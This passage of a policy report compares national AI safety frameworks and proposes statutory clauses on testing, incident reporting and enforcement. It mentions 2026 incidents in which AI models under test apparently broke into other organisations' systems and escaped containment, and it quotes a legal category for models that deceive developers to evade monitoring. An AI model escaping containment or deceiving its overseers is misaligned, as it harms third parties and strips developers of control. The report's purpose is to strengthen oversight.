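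In May 2024 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, published a guide to generative AI after consulting companies and other governments. Its nine parts include accountability, data, incident reporting, security and independent testing. A third guide, from January 2026, covers AI agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what they are responsible for.

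The agent guide would have been useful during the break-ins of summer 2026, because anyone following it would have given an agent under test a short list of systems it could reach, instead of relying on the agent to stay within its limits. The welfare ministry could use the guide in the same way if it later let the chatbot fill in claims. For example, it could let the chatbot draft an application but require the claimant's approval to submit it.

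Singapore also offers free software, AI Verify, for testing AI systems against a set of principles. Singapore and NIST published a "crosswalk", a table that matches the outcomes in NIST's framework with the checks in AI Verify, so a company can use one set of records for both.

All three guides are voluntary. They are easier to read than NIST's 72 outcomes and more specific about chatbots and agents. But the guides are mainly for organisations that build products on existing models, and don't set the point at which a frontier model becomes too dangerous to release.

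### The EU's safety and security chapter

The EU's code of practice has a chapter on managing the dangers of frontier models. The European Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting. They worked on it for nine months and revised several drafts after comments from developers, civil society and other experts. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call the result "the best framework of its kind in the world". They are judging their own work, but it is difficult to name another government-backed text that covers the subject in as much detail.

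The chapter concentrates on four dangers. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, list them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour. A developer that signs up has to deal with them in roughly this order:

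1. Write a safety framework of its own. It divides each danger into tiers, describes the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when a future model will reach a tier that no existing model has reached.
2. Run quick tests throughout development, at trigger points that the developer picks in advance. A trigger could be an amount of training, or a new permission such as internet access.
3. Carry out a full assessment before release. The developer identifies the dangers, analyses each one and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and begins the assessment again.
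4. Report to the EU's AI Office on what it did.
5. Keep watching the model after release and report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

This resembles a company safety policy because the drafters took the if-then idea and made it more demanding. Under the measures that the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared with five companies' policies, signatories must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its risks are acceptable, and document who is responsible for those risks at every level of the company. Whenever developers change their frameworks, they must record what changed and why, which would make it harder to drop thresholds as quietly as xAI did in 2025.

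The quick tests also apply to unreleased models, which the US order of June 2026 largely did not cover. A trigger point for internet access could have prompted OpenAI to reassess the model behind the Hugging Face breach during development, but OpenAI would have had to think of that trigger beforehand.

The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show by some other means that it meets the same EU duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply with the EU duties.

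The chapter also has gaps, because it lets the developer set the tiers and decide what risk is acceptable. The developer has to justify its choice, but the chapter contains no equivalent of a maximum error rate. This gives a frontier developer much the same freedom as the welfare ministry, although far more is at stake.

The chapter also applies to models, not to the products other companies build on them, so it would cover the model behind the welfare chatbot but not the chatbot's advice. The drafters expected it to bind only about 5 to 15 developers. They asked the Commission for a regular update, perhaps every two years, and for better protection for whistleblowers, because the code didn't settle either matter.

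A country that copies the chapter needs staff who can understand what developers submit. The drafters supported calls for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole, and recommended much higher pay than European officials usually get. A smaller country would need fewer people, but even ten good specialists may be hard to find. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a ministry would be asking developers to submit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain, but cautions that it may not fully satisfy the code.

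### China's framework and the rules around it

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers a broader range of problems in less detail. Two state-linked bodies published it: the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and the national emergency response centre for computer networks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), other contributors included government-adjacent technical organisations, research labs, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The first version came out in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later.

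Version 2.0 has four parts: principles, risks, technical measures and safety guidelines. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists the main changes as a finer classification of risks and a new grading system. Someone using the framework would sort risks by whether they come from the technology itself, its application or its wider effects on society. They would then grade the system by where people use it, how many use it and how capable it is. A national welfare chatbot would presumably get a higher grade than a shop's chatbot running on the same model, because a mistake could leave a family without income.

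The framework lists some of the same extreme dangers as the EU's chapter, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. It also covers the misuse of open-source models, which matters in a country whose leading developers publish many of them. But it is guidance with no legal force, and it doesn't specify which safeguard a given test result should trigger.

Since August 2023, binding rules in China have required developers whose public chatbots could influence opinion or mobilise people to register them and pass a security assessment before release. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) describes how to test for 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to unreliable service. This national standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and an English translation followed in May 2026. It is formally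 a recommendation, but it turns the goals of the binding rules into specific criteria, some with numerical pass marks, which an inspector can check much more easily than a general duty to manage risk.

Zhang and colleagues point out that these rules are mostly about content and security. A model could pass every test in the standard without anyone measuring how much it would help a novice build a weapon. They want China to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers keep if-then policies. China already has an unofficial template for this, a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop a release.

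China's binding rules also require models to uphold "core socialist values", so a country with free elections would want to borrow the method of setting pass marks without the political content. China's separate guidelines on AI emergencies sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and a new incident-reporting office could start with those categories.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's updates as annual. Anyone who wants to copy the framework should therefore first check for a version newer than 2.0. The same source notes that China's internet regulator has been in no rush to add binding law. This approach continued in May 2026, when TC260 issued an ethics and safety guideline that creates no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety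 Guidelines* (2026).

### South Korea and Japan: statutes first, details later

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places duties on companies that provide "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The Act left the size threshold for those models to a later decree and much of the practical detail to ministry guidance. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

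The later guidance matters for cases like the welfare chatbot. The Act's list of high-impact uses includes decisions about who qualifies for public services, so a system that rejected claims would probably count. A chatbot that only advises claimants is a less clear case, even though bad advice could also leave the widow without benefits if it led her not to apply.

Japan chose a lighter law, the AI Promotion Act, which contains no fines. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan national AI policy, and companies are expected to cooperate. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights, and can advise companies. Separate voluntary guidelines cover most of what a company should do.

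Both laws are more useful as models for organising a government's work than as lists of safety requirements. A country that translated either one would still have to write or borrow the technical requirements.

### How borrowing goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to treat a certificate for good management as proof that a product is safe. Suppose a welfare ministry buys a chatbot from a supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and skips its own tests. The certificate might cover only the department that makes the supplier's recruitment software. Even if it covered the chatbot team, the chatbot could still get 8% of minority-language questions wrong, and the ministry would find out only when claimants complained.

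Frontier developers can also be certified. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and in 2026 its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The certificate may still have been justified, since the standard doesn't specify how to isolate an agent under test. But a buyer who took it as evidence of how the models behave would have misunderstood what the certifier examined. Buyers should ask for the certificate's scope and, separately, for test results on the product.

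A law that refers to "the NIST framework as amended" would lose any provision that the US government removes from the framework. Naming version 1.0 is safer, provided that an official is assigned to review each new version and recommend which changes to accept. Many countries have a standards body that already does this for electrical goods.

Making a voluntary framework compulsory causes a different problem, because it may have no limits to enforce. NIST left pass marks out of its framework so that very different organisations could adapt it. If a law only orders every company to follow the framework, a careful company and a careless one can both submit extensive documentation, and an inspector has little basis for penalising the careless one. The legislature or regulator has to add the missing limits, at least for the uses that could do the most harm. For the chatbot, adding one sentence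 that applies the error limit separately to each language would help considerably.

Copying a framework's duties without the institutions that support them is just as unhelpful. A two-day reporting deadline does little good if nobody reads the reports at weekends.

### Choosing by purpose

| Text | Good for | Cost of adoption | Interoperability | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework 1.0 | Giving ministries and companies a shared method for managing AI risk | Low: free text, plus staff time | High: well known abroad and matched to Singapore's tests | Easy to see whether the documents exist, hard to judge them without added limits |
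| ISO/IEC 42001 | Screening suppliers' management | Low for government; companies pay for the text and the audits | High: certificates can count across borders | Easy, if the buyer reads the scope |
| EU safety and security chapter | Making frontier developers test for severe dangers | High: a legal basis and specialist staff | High with the EU; leading developers already prepare the documents | Hard: needs experts and access to the developer's evidence |
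| China's framework 2.0 and national standard | A broad list of risks, and content tests with pass marks | Medium: the political content needs replacing | Low outside China | Hard for the framework, easier for the standard |
| Singapore's model frameworks | Practical advice for organisations that use chatbots and agents | Low: free guides and software | High: matched to NIST's framework | Medium: the software produces results, but nobody has to publish them |
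| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A template for a statute with duties and modest fines | High: needs a decree, guidance and a ministry to run it | Uncertain: depends on local definitions | Depends on the guidance |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Coordinating policy without penalties | Low | Low: creates little evidence to exchange | Little to check |

No single row covers both the welfare chatbot and the model it runs on. For the chatbot, a ministry could use NIST's framework and set its own error limits, then use Singapore's guide if the chatbot later becomes an agent. For the model, it could require the developer by contract to supply the safety framework and test reports the developer prepares for the EU. This would cost the ministry far less than setting up its own version of the EU's AI Office.

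The contract is necessary because EU law protects the confidentiality of what developers send to the AI Office, so another government can't count on getting the reports from the EU. A large customer may be able to insist on seeing the reports, but a small one may get only the public summary and would then have to decide whether to rent the model anyway.

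## Writing the requirements

A ministry can ask for one developer's safety reports in a contract, but it needs a law to get them from every developer in its market. California and New York have passed such laws, and both turn company safety policies into legal duties. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states with such laws in August 2026.

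California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
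| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one |
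| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act itself |

New York amended its Act before it took effect. The fines of $10 million and $30 million in older summaries come from the version the legislature passed in June 2025.

CSIS compared nine frameworks and found four duties in all of them: to write a safety policy, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The bills that went furthest beyond industry practice failed. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California applies its law to affect AI governance well beyond the state, so the law's wording is worth reading closely.

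### Which developers the law covers

Most drafters start with a compute threshold, because a developer can work out before training whether it will cross one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a short piece of text it learns from). About two of those operations happen when the model processes the token, and about four when the training process corrects the model's errors.

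A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The table compares it with three others:

| Model | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Operations | EU line, 10^25 | California line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented large model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
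| Invented smaller model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion, out of 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

Kimi K2 has as many parameters as the hypothetical large model but uses only a small part of them for each token. Training it took about a fortieth as much computation, which kept it below both thresholds.

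Compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable over time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match the hypothetical large model with 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and California's law would no longer cover the result. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on much of the large model's ability with little computation. After training, a model can become more dangerous if someone gives it better tools or more time to work on a problem, but the threshold doesn't account for either change. The threshold can also cover a large model that isn't very capable.

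California partly addresses this problem by counting the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning. The EU's solution is better because officials can also add models that fall below the compute threshold. A statute with a single threshold and no way to add models will miss a growing number of dangerous models each year.

A second test usually exempts small companies. California's SB 53 uses revenue, which makes sense for a start-up but less so for a company funded by investors. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the test for a "large" developer in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, as $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in spending on AI development over 36 months. A developer that earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion on AI over three years would not have to publish a safety policy under SB 53, but the federal bill would require it to publish one, undergo a yearly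 independent audit and register.

The law could also place duties on other businesses. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered companies that rent out computing power. SB 53 and RAISE do not cover them.

### Which risks count

A narrow framework covers only a few listed catastrophes. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same thresholds.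 The EU's broader approach also covers large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm.

A short list lets a small regulator concentrate on a few dangers. But it leaves out fraud, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a country that adopts one needs other laws for those.

SB 53's numerical thresholds are hard to apply before any harm has occurred. A model might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people, which is an expected toll of 10 deaths. SB 53 doesn't say whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is "material", so each developer can decide. The phrase "single incident" is also ambiguous. If an agent stole $5 million from each of 300 hospitals, the total would be $1.5 billion, but its developer could argue that these were 300 separate incidents.

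A drafter can fix the second problem by adding "or a series of related incidents". Fixing the first requires somebody to state how much risk is too much, which legislators tend to avoid. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI regulation, starting with defining the harms and the acceptable risks.

### Testing before release and during internal use

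California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. A large developer must describe in its policy how it tests for catastrophic risks, then publish a summary of the results when it releases a new frontier model. Legislators in California and New York considered compulsory outside checks and dropped them, while Illinois kept them.

OpenAI's federal blueprint goes further by requiring the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop the release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

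By December, Congress was considering powers of that kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. These powers are a big change from the state laws, which omit SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

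Any compulsory government evaluation needs a rule for what happens when the evaluator is late. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer may release the model anyway. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and CAISI can finish 20 evaluations. Ten of the 30 models, not necessarily the safest ones, would reach the public without an evaluation. If developers instead had to wait for approval, an understaffed agency could hold up the whole industry. A single extension of fixed length is a reasonable compromise, as long as the legislature funds enough evaluators.

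Tests tied to the release date can't prevent incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before developers deploy them "both internally and externally". SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

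A quarterly summary can easily arrive after the harm. A stronger clause would require testing before a risky step, such as "A developer may not connect a covered model to the internet, or to any system outside its test environment, until it has completed the tests in Schedule 2 and a named manager has approved the connection." This clause applies to unreleased models, and an inspector can check compliance from the connection logs.

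### Safeguards for each level of danger

SB 53 and RAISE require a developer to say which test results would cause concern and what it would then do, but they leave both choices almost entirely to the developer.

Two Democratic senators proposed in late 2026 that government should decide instead. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, published hers on 7 October, at a time when states, companies and the White House were each going their own way, as Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, notes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) gives her six principles:

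1. Clear, enforceable federal safety standards.
2. Continuous testing and auditing to check that developers meet them.
3. Disclosure, oversight and consequences.
4. Partnerships between government and companies for the public good.
5. Protections for children, support for workers, and human oversight of important decisions.
6. American leadership in getting other countries to adopt common standards.

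The second proposal is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) by Mark Kelly, a senator from Arizona, whose press release of 17 November appears on Targeted News Service. Kelly wants federal agencies to define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. This would treat AI as the United States treats nuclear material and dangerous germs. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets biosafety levels for laboratories.

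| | Cantwell | Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | NIST, with other federal agencies | NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence, security and health agencies |
| What they produce | Measurable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Hazard levels with matching safeguards, published within six months |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, AI that improves itself, agents that escape from tests | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control |
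| Who checks | Independent auditors before release, with continuous testing by government and outside experts | Federal examiners who work inside the companies while they build models |
| What else it covers | Children, workers, open-source models, international cooperation | Military AI, with liability for contractors that knowingly hide serious risks |

Cantwell's list of dangers fits the events of summer 2026 better because it includes agents that escape from secure test environments. Kelly's plan is better on safeguards. Developers whose models reached the same level would need the same protections, so none would lose customers by being stricter than the law required. His examiners would also see models long before release.

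Biosafety levels are a closer match for AI than the categories used for nuclear sites. The Department of Energy can base a nuclear facility's category largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which staff can measure, but nobody can measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack in the same way. Experts assign biosafety levels by judging how a germ spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Anthropic borrowed this idea for its first safety policy in 2023. Unlike a germ, a model can become more dangerous when somebody connects it to a web browser, so officials would have to assign a level to the model together with its tools and permissions, and reassess it when those changed.

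Six months is also very little time to write the tests. The agencies could meet the deadline by publishing levels described in terms such as "significant capability to assist an attack", but that would bring back the vagueness Kelly wants to remove. A usable level needs a specific test result and a response that the developer must make to it. With the 20 practice networks from the earlier cyberattack example, it could read: "A model that breaks into two or more of the 20 networks is at Level 3. Before offering it to the public, its developer must show that its filters stop at least 99% of attempts by hired attackers." Experts could argue about both numbers, but everybody would know what the rule was. Microsoft's proposals for licences and safety brakes would also need trigger points this specific.

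### Security

Eight of the nine frameworks CSIS reviewed ask developers to protect model weights. The exception is a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". OpenAI's blueprint uses the same phrase and adds protection against insiders.

"Unreleased" is a poor choice of word because it may not cover the secret weights of a chatbot that the public can already use. A thief would gain a lot from those weights. "Weights that the developer has not published" clearly includes them.

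Deciding how much protection to demand is harder. "Reasonable security" could mean a good password policy or a guarded building with no internet connection. The clause can instead name the attacker that the protection must stop, such as a criminal gang, an employee with legitimate access or a foreign intelligence service. Stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more than stopping a gang, so demanding it for every covered model would be wasteful. The clause could require the strongest protection starting at one of Kelly's higher hazard levels.

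Weight security prevents unauthorized access to a model's weights, but the 2026 incidents also involved models escaping containment. Containment needs separate rules, because a company can fully secure its weights while its agents operate freely on the internet. The Commons committee treats "enforceable containment" as a separate gap.

Published weights pose a separate problem because the developer can't recall them. The committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, and Cantwell wants special standards for open-source models. A sensible minimum would be to require developers to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, because people who download it will remove them.

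### Incident reporting

Deadlines get most of the attention, but the definition of an incident matters more. SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

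The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. Only the fourth heading would therefore have required OpenAI to report it, and the company could have disputed whether its agents had deceived it or merely acted faster than it could respond. The first heading wouldn't cover a foreign spy copying a frontier model's weights if nobody got hurt. A regulator would want to know about both events while there was still time to prevent injuries.

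Requiring reports of near misses would fix this. The clause could cover any theft of model weights and any case in which a model enters a system without permission, even if no one is harmed. This would produce more reports, some of them trivial, so the regulator would need staff to sort them.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. Suppose an engineer notices something odd on 3 March, and the company's lawyers conclude on 20 March that it was an incident. A 15-day deadline that runs from the engineer's discovery would expire on 18 March. A 72-hour deadline that runs from the lawyers' conclusion would expire on 23 March. The apparently stricter rule would produce the later report, and it would reward the company for delaying its conclusion. A safer rule would start the deadline when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident, and would accept a short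 first report with details to follow.

A reporting clause also needs to name who receives the reports and set rules on confidentiality. Defining which incidents must be reported can take years. The U.S. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies had to report. The Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, proposed by Senator Mark Warner, would improve how the government tracks AI incidents.

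No reporting rule works well for open models, because a developer can't see what goes wrong once people run its model on their own computers. The law could instead give victims and researchers a way to report problems, as SB 53 does by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a company is ignoring its own policy or its staff's warnings about security. OpenAI reportedly ignored such warnings.

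SB 53 forbids developers to punish covered employees who report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, tell the employee each month what they have done about the report, and brief their directors on reports every quarter. These duties make the law better than a ban on retaliation alone, because directors who have been briefed can less easily claim they didn't know about a problem.

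The weakness of SB 53's special whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that the company had hidden a test result would have to rely on general employment law. So might a contractor, such as someone at Irregular, the outside firm whose faulty test let Meta's model onto the internet. Covering "anyone who works for the developer, directly or through a contractor" would close most of this gap and add very little burden.

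The law should also protect people who turn out to be wrong, if they had reasonable grounds for concern. An engineer usually can't prove a model is dangerous without the tests she says the company skipped.

### Publication

Publication lets outsiders compare a developer's conduct with its promises. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety policy and, by the day it deploys a new frontier model, a transparency report. If this law had applied to Grok 4, xAI would have had to publish the safety results by the day it released the model, rather than later. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

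Companies can black out trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security. SB 53 requires them to describe what they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. But the state has no full copy to compare with the public one unless it asks for it. A better law would require companies to file the full version with the regulator in confidence, and would name an official who can overrule a redaction.

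A duty to publish "a summary" can also produce reports that nobody can compare. One company may describe its cyberattack tests in ten pages with success rates, while another writes that it "conducted extensive testing". A one-page form in the law's schedule would help. It could have fields for the name of each test, who ran it, the number of attempts, the result, and the threshold in the company's policy.

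### Revision dates

SB 53 requires developers to review their policies at least once a year and, if they make a material change, to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. From January 2027, the state's technology department must also recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of frontier models and developers.

The first route would expose a company that weakened its policy but wouldn't stop it. A developer could double its danger threshold as long as it published a paragraph explaining why. The second route gives advice to the legislature, which may ignore it, so California could keep a compute threshold that was widely known to be out of date.

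A legislature can instead let the regulator change technical details itself. This is faster but gives officials more power and increases the risk of regulatory capture. Legislatures usually guard against this by requiring the regulator to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons for its decision. It seems best for the legislature to set the duties and maximum penalties, and for the regulator to update the compute threshold, tests and pass marks at least once a year. An expiry date for the compute threshold would force somebody to review it.

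### What a law can require before good tests exist

OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, contains most of these clauses. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a mark-up of it on 18 June 2026, in which she asked what it would take to build each provision.

Her main objection is that important terms lack definitions and agreed tests. The clearest case is "severe risk", which the blueprint never defines, even though the duty to evaluate models, whistleblower protection and liability for harm all depend on it. Employees couldn't know whether a warning qualified for protection, and courts couldn't know which harms made a developer liable. Loss of control also has no accepted measure, and neither does recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI), although OpenAI puts it at the centre of its argument.

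OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the missing measurements with the developers. Khan accepts that the companies have most of the expertise, but warns that whoever writes the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so a law that looks neutral could become an industry-led framework in practice. She wants the methods to be published and independently checked, and a public body to make the final decision.

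The best reply is that a law can start with disclosure, and Khan largely agrees. She considers the transparency clause the most "build-ready" item in the blueprint, because companies already publish safety policies and reports, and SB 53 and the EU's code provide models for the requirements. A regulator can require a company to publish the threshold it uses for a cyberattack test without knowing what the right threshold is. After a year of comparable reports, officials would know much more about which tests work.

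If a report reveals a frightening result, a regulator that can only require disclosure can do little about it. One way to address this is a duty of care like the one Brookings proposed. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators debated one in September 2026 that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

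OpenAI wants the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan's other warning is that if Congress cancelled those laws first, developers could face years with no working rules, because CAISI would still be writing its tests. A country replacing its rules can avoid this gap by keeping the old duties in force until the regulator confirms that the new ones work.

The first version of the law could therefore require publication, incident reports, weight security and whistleblower protection immediately. Compulsory pass marks could follow one danger at a time, starting with cyberattacks, because testers can already count how many practice networks a model breaks into. A pass mark for loss of control would have to come later, but the rule on connecting unreleased models to the internet could apply from the first day.

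## Verifying and enforcing the framework

A law can forbid developers to connect an untested model to the internet, but an engineer in a hurry may do it anyway if nobody reads the connection logs. Regulators in older industries have long dealt with firms that accept rules and then neglect them. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US research organisation, examined this problem in nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care, payment cards and government contracting for their report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

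The study covers only security, meaning protection against theft, misuse and tampering. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time. The researchers had too little public data on firms' security to say which approach protects best, but they found much clearer evidence of how rules fail.

### How rules failed in other industries

Many regulators begin by letting firms assess their own compliance. In the early years of the US medical privacy law, the health department relied mainly on hospitals, insurers and their contractors to do this. When it started auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department had also let contractors attest that they followed its cybersecurity rules, but in 2019 auditors found that some didn't use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors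 now have to pass an outside assessment to win a contract. Frontier developers know far more about computer security than a small clinic does, but they have the same reason to judge their own compliance generously.

Outside checks can fail too. Companies that handle card payments use approved scanning tools to look for weaknesses in their networks. Researchers who tested the scanners found that some missed well-known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses had received certificates. An AI regulator could guard against this by testing its auditors, for example by building a practice environment with a deliberate flaw and seeing which auditors find it.

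Some regulators had too few people. The medical privacy law covers more than a million organisations, yet the number of investigators enforcing it fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60, while breaches and complaints rose. The federal programme that approves cloud services became so slow that some agencies used unapproved services instead. A regulator of frontier AI would have a much more manageable job because it would watch only a dozen or so companies, though each would need far more expert attention than a clinic does.

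Others lacked the legal power to enforce their rules. The US electricity industry ran its own voluntary reliability rules for decades, and some companies didn't fully follow them. The industry body eventually asked Congress for the power to penalize violators, and got it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. CEPA's electricity proposal for AI borrows from this system, which gained legal force only after the voluntary version didn't work well enough.

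Government programmes have their own weaknesses. The US Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. In 2023 the law behind the programme expired, and the government could no longer enforce the rules. An expiry date is useful for a compute threshold because it forces a review, but it is dangerous for inspection powers because enforcement can lapse.

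### Four things a regime needs

Mitch and colleagues conclude that rules work less well when any of four elements is weak. The table applies these elements to the rule on connecting unreleased models to the internet.

| Element | What the rule needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | An agency with legal power over developers and staff who can read network logs | The agency collects logs that nobody understands |
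| Requirements | A list of tests to finish and a named manager who must approve the connection | The developer and the inspector argue about whether a test counts |
| Verification | Logs that engineers can't edit, and unannounced inspections | The agency hears about a breach from the victim |
| Enforcement | A deadline for fixing the problem, then fines or an order to stop | The developer treats violations as a business expense |

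Requirements can prescribe a method or an outcome. A rule that every site with dangerous chemicals must have a fence is easy to inspect, but it makes little sense for a laboratory on a university campus, where locked doors would do more good. A rule that every site must keep intruders away from the chemicals suits the laboratory too, but inspectors then have to judge each site's plan. A framework for AI can use both kinds of requirement. It could prescribe how developers log and approve internet connections, which hardly varies between companies, and let each developer show how it keeps agents inside their test environment.

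Most regulators in the study rarely punish anyone. They usually give the firm a list of problems and a deadline for fixing them, and reserve penalties for serious, repeated or deliberate violations. Some also publicize violations. The health department lists every breach that affects more than 500 people on a website that critics call the "wall of shame". Publicity works when customers care and can switch to another firm, so it would have less effect on a developer whose customers depend heavily on its model.

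### RAND's four models

The researchers sketch four ways to apply these lessons to AI developers. The last column gives their own estimates, which nobody has tested.

| Model | Who has to comply | Who checks | Harshest sanction | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors and hackers | Fines and a halt to training or release | High |
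| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal agencies to use their models | An accredited assessor that the developer chooses | Loss of federal business | Medium |
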